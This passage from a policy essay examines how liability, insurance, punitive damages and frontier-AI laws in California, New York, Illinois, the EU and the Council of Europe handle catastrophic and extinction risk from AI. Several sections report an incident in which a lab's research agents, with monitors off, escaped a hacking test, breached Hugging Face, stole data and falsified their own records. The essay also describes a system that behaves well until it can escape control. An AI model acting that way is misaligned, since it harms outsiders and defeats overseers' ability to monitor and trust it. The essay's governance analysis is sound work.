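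None of this defines an effective remedy, as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights noted in *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017). It argued that a fair procedure is not enough if victims get nothing from it. Similarly, Türk wrote in his foreword to a guide by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2024) that people find it hard to feel their rights are real without effective remedies.

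If Türk is right, catastrophic risk is a serious problem for the whole framework. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no court to order payment. A lesser catastrophe could leave survivors with claims far larger than any developer's assets. Remedy would fail where the harm is greatest, and people's right to life would mean least when the threat to their lives is gravest. Companies would also have less reason to prevent harm, because they take care partly to avoid having to pay for it.

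Remedy is already weak for ordinary AI harms. Corporate and regulatory frameworks rarely guarantee it, according to IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that research on responsible AI has made much more progress on preventing harm than on compensating for it.

### Near misses, catastrophes and extinction

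The objection applies more strongly to some dangerous events than to others. In a near miss, a system does limited harm but could easily have done much more. The table compares what remedy can do after a near miss, after a catastrophe with survivors, and after extinction.

| Form of remedy | Near miss | Catastrophe with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Often possible | Possible for some property and public services, but not for the dead | Impossible |
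| Compensation | The company can usually pay in full | The company may be able to pay only a small part | Nobody is left to receive it |
| Punishment | A fine can change the company's conduct | A fine takes money that victims need, but courts can still punish executives | Impossible |
| Guarantee that it will not recur | Protects everyone the system endangered | Protects the survivors | Useless |
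| Injunction before the event | Possible if somebody sees the danger | Possible if somebody sees the danger | Possible if somebody sees the danger |

After a near miss, most of the people in danger have suffered no loss that a court could measure. They need a guarantee that the company will not endanger them again. OpenAI's new rules for pausing and restarting tests partly provide this, but the company can change them. The rules would be a much better guarantee if an outsider could inspect the tests and enforce the rules.

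Survivors of a catastrophe need money, medical care and working public services. They also need to know what happened, and even a bankrupt developer can help with that by handing over its records. If people had lost control of their government to AI systems, restitution would mean restoring that control. Under the strict definition of loss of control, this would be extremely difficult or impossible.

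### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a developer causes $1 trillion of harm, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $1 million each. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 times as much.

Anthropic is one of the richest frontier developers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, the company would need almost 15 years to pay $1 trillion even if it had no expenses, but it had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If all of that went to the victims of a $1 trillion harm, they would get about 15 cents for every dollar they lost. They would probably get less, because a lender might withdraw the credit and suppliers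 would have claims too. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. Such a company has too little financial reason to be careful. Suppose a developer can pay at most $150 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $2 billion a year. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year, which is well above the cost of the precaution. But the developer's expected bill would fall only from $1.5 billion to $750 million a year, so it would lose money by taking the precaution. If the possible harm were $16 trillion, the precaution would reduce the expected harm by $80 billion a year, but the developer would still save only $750 million.

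In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that inability to pay is the main reason AI companies take too little care. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, finds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay a $20 billion liability, though many start-ups could not. He thinks the race for market share and overconfident founders matter more, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident. He may be right about their motives, but he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and the harm in the example is 50 times larger.

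### Compulsory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. With their own money at stake, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers, charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, and insist on repairs. They would reassess a developer when it began a major training run or published a model's weights. Weil answers the objection that nobody has the data to price the insurance by noting that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of satellite losses.

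For now, insurers are wary. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI has struggled to buy as much cover as it may need, and that some insurers have begun to exclude AI incidents from their policies. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves many of the worst scenarios uninsured.

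Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers limit this by making the company pay part of each claim and by checking its precautions. Trout wants a specialised insurer, preferably one that the developers own jointly, to cover catastrophic risks. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring through its own subsidiary.

Even a well-run scheme would add only a limited incentive to take precautions. In the example, $20 billion of cover would raise the money available from $150 billion to $170 billion. The precaution would then save the developer and its insurer a combined $850 million a year, still less than half of what the precaution costs. Weil accepts that insurers would have little reason to price extreme risks, because they could not pay for the worst catastrophes either. His best argument is that the same precautions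 help against small and large harms. Stronger containment could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and it would also make a more dangerous escape less likely.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of nuclear operators, and if one reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others must contribute. Trout recommended a version of this for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, up to a fixed limit, whether or not it was at fault. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or work out which of several companies to sue, and insurers would know the most they could lose.

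Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the nuclear cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. A cap may also discourage precautions. Trout replies that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway. That is a good reply if the cap is close to the company's assets, but not if it is far below them. With a $20 billion cap, the developer in the example would save only $100 million a year by taking the precaution, instead of $750 million. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil rejects the cap for AI because it serves to compensate people rather than to prevent catastrophes. He adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet say the same of frontier AI.

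Friedman would raise more money by making all frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. If five developers had $150 billion each, victims could claim up to $750 billion. The precaution would then save the industry $3.75 billion a year, so the other four would have good reason to demand it or help pay for it. But $750 billion is less than 5% of $16 trillion, and a careful company might go bankrupt because of a careless one. Friedman would charge riskier companies more, based on figures such as their computing power and AI revenue, but those figures measure a company's size better than its safety.

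The state could pay for the rest. The US government already shares the cost of insured terrorism losses, up to an annual limit of $100 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments would have to help the victims of a major disaster anyway, so they should charge developers for the risk in advance. In the example, a fair charge for the $850 billion the developer could not pay would be $8.5 billion a year. Halving the risk would halve the charge, and the saving would cover the cost of the precaution.

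This only works if the charge follows the actual risk. The government set nuclear plants' fees by multiplying each reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, so operators could not lower their fees by running a reactor more safely. Trout would base the charge on a survey of experts that rewards honest answers. Such a survey might reveal what developers privately believe, but it cannot produce knowledge that nobody has. At $1 million a life, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean an annual charge of $8 trillion, which would put the developer out of business. If the chance were one in a billion, the charge would be $8 million, which the developer would hardly notice.

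The state could never pay out on that policy. Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risk, and that his charge is really a tax. He suggests spending the money on safety research, which could make extinction less likely but would not be compensation.

### Damages for what nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller harm reveals such a risk, courts should make the company pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

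One of his examples is an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The court would compensate them for their illness, but would also ask how much risk of an uninsurable disaster the company created when it trained and used a system that behaves this way. Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

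S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the total expected harm that nobody could compensate, CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is all compensable harm from the system. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the chance of injury also halves that risk, EP is 1, and if it cuts the risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

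Suppose the system created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If each life is valued at $1 million, N is $8 billion. If the system also caused $10 million in compensable harm, a plaintiff who suffered $1 million of it would receive a tenth of N, or $800 million, assuming EP equals EA. The company would pay $8 billion in total, compared with $10 million in ordinary damages.

A developer that expected such awards would have reason to reduce the risk of extinction, which no payment after the event could do. But a court would have to estimate what that risk was when the company trained or released the system, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. Trout objects that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that companies might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer.

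The proposal also needs near misses to be common. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion. Covering extinction would require 400,000 near misses for every extinction. The most dangerous systems might give no warning at all, since a system with the goal of escaping human control could behave well until it had the chance to escape.

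Companies might also learn to prevent the warning incidents without preventing the catastrophe, as Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He hopes to discourage this by giving EP a lot of weight in the formula. A simpler danger is that developers will hide near misses. A developer that could owe $8 billion for one has a strong reason to keep it secret, and may well succeed when its agents attack only its own network. Punitive damages would therefore have to come with compulsory incident reporting and heavy penalties for hiding incidents.

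### Remedy before the harm

None of these schemes could repair extinction, but under the Guiding Principles remedy includes more than money. The Working Group recommends a "bouquet" of remedies to prevent, redress and deter harm. The prospect of irreparable harm is a reason to use the preventive remedies early, just as under Principle 24 companies should first address harms that delay would make irremediable.

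Suppose a developer plans to repeat OpenAI's hacking tests with the monitors off. People who fear the consequences could complain through the developer's own channel before anyone was hurt, and an independent adjudicator could require the developer to answer them. If national law allowed it, a court could forbid the test until an inspector had confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet.

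Someone can ask for such an order only if they know about the test, and in July 2026 people outside OpenAI did not. Developers would therefore have to give notice of their most dangerous work, at least to a regulator. An escaped system could threaten anyone, so billions of people could complain, and an association or public body would probably have to act for them. The court would still have to decide how much danger justifies an order, and the Guiding Principles do not help with that.

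It is doubtful whether an order like this counts as remedy. The Guiding Principles address potential harms through prevention, and under the commentary on Principle 25, remedy aims to make good harms "that have occurred". A guarantee that OpenAI's agents will not break into another company fits that description, because the first breach had victims. An injunction against a system that has harmed nobody does not fit, unless exposing people to the risk already wrongs them. McCarthy thinks it does, so on his view the court would be ending a wrong already under way, as when it orders a factory to stop polluting a river. On Thomson's view, nobody's right has yet been infringed, so the order is only prevention.

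The more natural reading is that prevention replaces remedy where extinction is concerned, but a valuable part of remedy survives. In due diligence, a company chooses its own precautions. A right to remedy lets other people take that choice to someone independent who can overrule it, and they can have that power before any harm occurs. A court can still reopen job applications after a retailer has overlooked bias in its hiring software, but if a developer overlooks that its system could kill everyone, only a challenge made before the system escapes can help.

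## What do today's frontier safety rules rest on?

A court can stop a dangerous test only if someone has the right to ask it to. The new rules for frontier developers rarely give that right to the people in danger. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. European Union officials gained the power to enforce their rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

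All four sets of rules deal directly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which UN guidance on business and human rights has mostly left out. They also require several steps of due diligence: companies must assess risks, respond to what they find and report on it. The rules differ from the Guiding Principles mainly in whom companies must answer to.

### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

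California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by its possible result. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

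- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers both misuse and loss of control, and nobody has to work out whose rights are at stake before applying it. But the figure of 50 is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

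Under the Guiding Principles, one death can be a severe harm, but California's threshold applies to the total harm from a single incident. If escaped agents shut down ventilators in 40 hospitals on different days and killed ten people each time, a court might treat these as 40 separate incidents, each too small to meet the threshold, even though 400 people had died.

Measuring property damage in dollars also favours people who own expensive property. If an incident destroyed 1,000 homes worth $1.1 million each, the damage would exceed the $1 billion threshold. If it destroyed 100,000 homes worth $5,000 each, the damage would reach only half the threshold, though far more people would be homeless. Under human rights due diligence, a company would treat the poorer families' loss as at least as serious, because those families would find it harder to recover.

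SB 53 specifies the size of the harm in numbers but not its probability. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and their own precautions. The law does not forbid a developer to release a model that carries a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, as long as the developer publishes its safety framework, follows it and reports honestly.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are five to eight such companies. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but civil penalties apply only to large ones. Under the Guiding Principles, a start-up with a model that could help make a pathogen would need strong precautions however little it earned.

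SB 53 goes further on internal use than most human rights guidance for technology companies. It requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, and to send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement is valuable because OpenAI's research model had no customers when it attacked Hugging Face.

### Who can complain in California

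Only California's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes.

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual summary must be anonymized. A family who believed that an AI system had killed a relative could therefore report it and never learn what the developer had told the state.

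Every frontier developer must also publish a way for people to contact it. This is a little like the complaints channel in Principle 29, but the developer does not have to reply or meet the standards of Principle 31.

SB 53 gives strong individual claims only to the developer's own safety staff. If a company punishes an employee responsible for managing these risks for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, the employee can sue, seek an immediate order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The UN Working Group wanted a similar shift in the burden of proof for people harmed by AI systems, but SB 53 doesn't provide one, so they have only the claims they already had under other laws.

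### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved a heavily amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can carry penalties of $3 million each.

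The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) cannot be read as letting private individuals sue over violations. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits included in earlier drafts.

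Illinois uses the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and also rules out private lawsuits under the act. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

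The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report. These rules meet part of Türk's demand for outside verification. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so an auditor could approve a developer that carefully followed a framework allowing far too much risk.

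### Fundamental rights in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that lists protecting fundamental rights among its purposes. Article 1 (AGORA's copy) aims to improve the internal market and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 3 Definitions*), so it gives probability a larger role than the Guiding Principles do.

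Developers of the most capable models must manage "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code lists systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

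The Code therefore puts fundamental rights and loss of control under one heading, but it does not treat them equally. A developer must always assess loss of control and define measurable levels of it, including at least one that its model has not reached. For discrimination or privacy, the developer first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk. If so, the developer may use other criteria when measurable levels are unsuitable.

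A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. The Guiding Principles don't impose the first two conditions. Biased scoring of job applicants may fail the first because much simpler software does it too. The second could exclude people in Lagos or Dhaka if the harm to them has no significant effect in Europe.

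In other respects the Code is closer to human rights due diligence. In deciding whether a risk is systemic, a developer considers how far it could reach and how hard it would be to reverse, which resemble the human rights criteria of scope and irremediable character. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment. Unlike SB 53, it bars a developer from going ahead with a model unless the developer has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests.

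The developer still sets the test for what is acceptable, but must justify it to the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents, examine models and require changes. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued for a year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion, a much stronger incentive than California's $1 million.

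The Code gives people whom a model could harm a small part in this process. It lists interviews and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups, among eight examples of how a developer might gather information, so the developer can choose other methods. Its closest provision to remedy is in the glossary, which treats a serious incident as resolved once the developer has taken steps to rectify the harm "if possible" and deal with the related risks. The Code does not specify who decides whether the victims have received enough.

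The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a violation. But the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and only companies that build products on those models have the special right to complain to it about the developers. Patients would not have that right even if their hospital, having used such a model in its own product, did.

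Other parts of the Act give individuals more. For example, organisations that use certain high-risk systems must tell people when AI plays a part in decisions about them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). This would help the job applicant who never learns why an employer rejected her. But a package of amendments postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

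The EU can therefore already fine a developer for handling loss of control badly, while the applicant has to wait another year. The amendments were mainly meant to simplify the Act and give businesses more time (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They also introduced the ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent. So the applicant's longer wait is not good evidence that fear of catastrophe displaced her claim.

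### Would OpenAI have had to report the July breach?

The breach of Hugging Face shows how much depends on these definitions. In California, a company must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- loss of control causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

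Nobody died or was injured in July, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so a duty to report would probably depend on the fourth category. The agents falsified some of their own records, but only in small and obvious ways. A regulator could argue that the category applies or that it doesn't. The stolen private data would not affect whether the incident had to be reported.

Under the EU Code, a developer must report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report must describe the harm and the "victim or affected group", so this rule takes privacy into account. But the AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI could argue that this exemption applied because it did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack.

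Even if both rules required OpenAI to file a report, the report would go to officials. Neither rule would require the company to tell the people whose data its agents took.

### The Council of Europe's alternative

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention instead starts from harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no minimum number of victims. States that ratify it must ensure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to challenge its use and can complain to a competent authority.

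The convention's research exemption is also narrower than the AI Act's. The convention exempts research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A hacking test that could reach other people's computers would fit that exception well.

The convention's weakness is its treatment of companies. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other companies each state can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. A frontier developer working for itself might therefore face strict duties in one country and few in another. The convention also binds only states that ratify it and does not apply to national defence.

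Under HUDERIA, the Council's voluntary method for assessing AI systems, an assessor studies the system and its setting, consults the people it may affect, rates the possible harms, and plans how to prevent or remedy them. The assessor rates harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, combining the UN's measures of severity with likelihood, which practitioners usually add. The method suits a hiring tool because the assessor can study a particular employer and its applicants. For a general-purpose model that might escape from a laboratory, the assessor would have no particular setting to study and would still need the developer's tests.

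| Rules | What harm counts | Who enforces them | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Attorney General | Report an incident, with no right to a reply |
| New York (from 2027) | Same as California | Attorney General, with an office in the financial regulator | Same as California |
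| Illinois (from 2027) | Same as California | Attorney General, with yearly audits from 2028 | Same as California, and read a redacted audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk, including risk to fundamental rights | AI Office, under the AI Act | Give views if the developer asks |
| Council of Europe convention | Harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Each state that ratifies it | Get information and complain to an authority |

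### Promises that developers write themselves

California's law turns a large developer's safety framework into a legal duty, because the developer can be fined for breaking it. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to pausing training when a model reaches a certain capability would break the law by continuing, but it could continue legally if it had said only that it may consider a pause. Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language in most of the twelve frameworks they studied, often on the most important decisions. They add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

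Developers can also weaken their frameworks, though California requires them to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. Several of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied measure their risk relative to competitors. If all of them did so, standards could fall across the industry without any company looking riskier than the others. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly describe research directions, so a court would have little to enforce.

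OpenAI's framework and the UN Guiding Principles both use the word "irremediable" to describe serious harm. In the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a risk gets the company's closest attention only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses the term to select dangers that could kill thousands of people, while the Guiding Principles also apply it to one worker who loses a limb. Requiring a risk to be measurable could exclude some of the unfamiliar dangers that due diligence is supposed to find.

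Google is the clearest case for comparing a safety framework with a human rights policy. The company has long been publicly committed to the Guiding Principles and has a central human rights programme to carry out that commitment. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a separate Frontier Safety Framework based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. In 2025 the framework assigned reviews of dangerous models to the company's safety and compliance councils, and did not derive its thresholds from the human rights commitment. Some division of work makes sense because specialists need to run the tests, but a human rights team that takes no part in setting the thresholds cannot ask who would suffer most if those thresholds were wrong.

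Anthropic has used human rights differently, drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 2023 when it wrote the principles for training its model Claude. This may affect how Claude answers a question about torture, but it gives nobody a claim against Anthropic. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, deals with the company's own conduct, and a designated officer oversees the policy. Like the other two frameworks, it starts from what a model can do.

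### Protection without a claim

The state laws treat people as a population to be protected. California's legislators gave public safety, transparency and innovation as their reasons, and New York's gave similar reasons. The EU's rules are mixed, because they aim to protect fundamental rights but leave that job to developers and the AI Office. Only the Council of Europe's convention clearly treats the people affected as having claims of their own, and it puts the least direct pressure on developers.

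A law can protect rights without letting everyone sue. Speed limits protect pedestrians' right to life, even though a pedestrian cannot sue every speeding driver. Public enforcement also has an advantage when a danger threatens everyone, because an enforcer can act before anyone knows who the victims will be. Whatever reasons legislators gave for them, the state frontier safety laws do some of what governments should do under the first pillar of the Guiding Principles. They leave out most of the third pillar, access to remedy.

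A rights-based approach could add a duty to warn those at risk to California's rule on incident reports. Suppose an escaped agent shuts down equipment at one hospital, injures a patient, and holds stolen passwords for 40 other hospitals. The developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours because more people are in imminent danger, but it does not have to tell the 40 hospitals. If it had to warn them directly, their staff could change the passwords without waiting for an official to pass the message on.

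Similar duties already exist. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must generally tell the regulator about a data breach, and also tell the people affected if it puts their rights at high risk. The European Court of Human Rights likewise expected Italy to inform residents about the waste around them. A public announcement might help other attackers, so the developer could warn the hospitals privately and publish the details once they were safe.

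The developer would also have to consider which hospitals were least able to protect themselves. A large city hospital may have security staff on duty all night, while staff at a rural clinic may not read an email until morning. Calling the clinic first would take very little effort, but a rule that counts only the total number of victims gives the developer no reason to consider it.

Direct warnings would do little against a threat to everyone alive, because most people could not take any precautions. It would help more to change the same part of the law so that the Office of Emergency Services had to review serious reports from the public and give reasons for its decisions. An association of scientists or patients could then ask the office to examine a planned test without having to prove that its members were in more danger than anyone else, and the office would have to consider accounts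 other than the developer's.

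## What else could ground a developer's duties?

California, New York and Illinois regulate catastrophic risk without giving anyone a right not to be endangered. Their legislators still need a reason to restrict developers and a way to decide how much danger is too much. The Guiding Principles offer a way to rank dangers, but not a way to decide when the remaining risk is low enough to release a model. Five other approaches to uncertain dangers might do better.

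### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle, that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay, has weak and strong versions. Under the best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should take cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and campaigners at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

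Under the Rio version, a developer could not ignore the risk of an escape just because experts disagree about it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions like this one sensible. He suggests that the response should depend on the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulation. The Hugging Face breach showed that agents can get out of a test and attack outsiders, so on this scale it supports at least compulsory disclosure.

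Sunstein rejects the strong version because every option, including doing nothing, carries risk. If a regulator blocks a model that would have sped up work on a malaria vaccine, children may die. A regulator who must avoid every possible harm can therefore neither block the model nor allow it. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they look at one danger at a time and feel losses more keenly than missed gains.

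Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that American law already uses strong precaution. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new medicine off the market until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective, and this has not paralysed the agency. A law could put the burden of proof on a company without demanding zero risk, by letting the company show that the benefits outweigh the risks. But drug makers can test a medicine on volunteers, and no comparable trial could test whether an AI system would cause human extinction, so a law for AI would have to specify what counts as proof.

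In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel argues that a precaution is consistent only if the rule that justifies it does not also count against it. The rule "ban anything that might cause serious harm" fails this test in the vaccine case, because the ban might also cause serious harm. Limiting the rule to things that might cause extinction avoids the contradiction, because delaying the vaccine would not end humanity. Steel adds that regulators should choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass.

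*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) likewise reserves the principle for harms that could ruin a whole system. Crossing the road carelessly falls outside it, because the person crossing may die but the harm does not spread to everyone else.

This reply works until a developer argues that delay could also cause extinction, by letting a less careful rival release its model first. The narrower rule then counts against both releasing the model and holding it back. A regulator could demand evidence for the claim about the rival, just as the developer demands evidence about escape. Hopster observes that scholars of the principle agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility. But a dangerous race between developers meets that standard, so the contradiction may remain.

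The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the principle's core to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, taking it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. A worldwide halt to frontier AI doesn't qualify, because it would require giving up too much and perhaps wouldn't be sure to work. Turning on the monitors that OpenAI already had in July 2026 comes closer, though they could not have guaranteed safety. Steel objects that such cases are too easy to teach us much, because almost any sensible rule would give the same answer. That may be true in philosophy, but a developer can still fail to act in an easy case, as OpenAI did when it did not turn the monitors on.

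### Duties that come with dangerous activities

In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case decided in 1868, a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply a similar rule of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Anyone who profits from creating an unusual danger has to pay for the harm it causes, and the victims need not prove what the company did wrong. Such a rule would help people harmed by an AI system that even its developer does not understand.

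The rule suits loss of control better than misuse, because a stranger's deliberate act can be a defence. Nuclear law is stricter. According to Kierans and colleagues, operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI developer would be liable for an attack by someone who stole its poorly guarded model weights.

If courts decided that running software is not abnormally dangerous, victims would have to prove negligence. A developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although few tugs carried one. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards can already influence what courts consider reasonable care.

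The main objection to relying on liability is that it makes developers pay for harm without forbidding anything, and it fails if the developer cannot pay or nobody is left to sue. The law therefore also needs a duty that applies before harm occurs.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, describes such a duty for states in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. They define that risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. A low probability of merely significant harm may not count, because the test is the combined effect of probability and magnitude.

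The commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known. A state still has the duty even if the people running an activity underestimated its danger, and it must keep looking for activities that have become dangerous. It does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. In 1986, after the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

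The articles cover only harm that follows physically from an activity. In the commission's example of a weapons stockpile, they cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because explosives are dangerous in themselves, but not the risk that a government will use the weapons in a war, because that would require a decision. By analogy, the articles might cover an AI system that escapes and shuts down a power grid, but probably not a terrorist's use of published weights. A lawyer could also argue that a model has no physical quality at all, since it is software.

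The articles on transboundary harm do not directly bind anyone. They are addressed to states, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). A state can still fulfil the duty in the articles by licensing its companies. The articles set no probability below which a possible disaster stops mattering.

### A limit of one in 10,000

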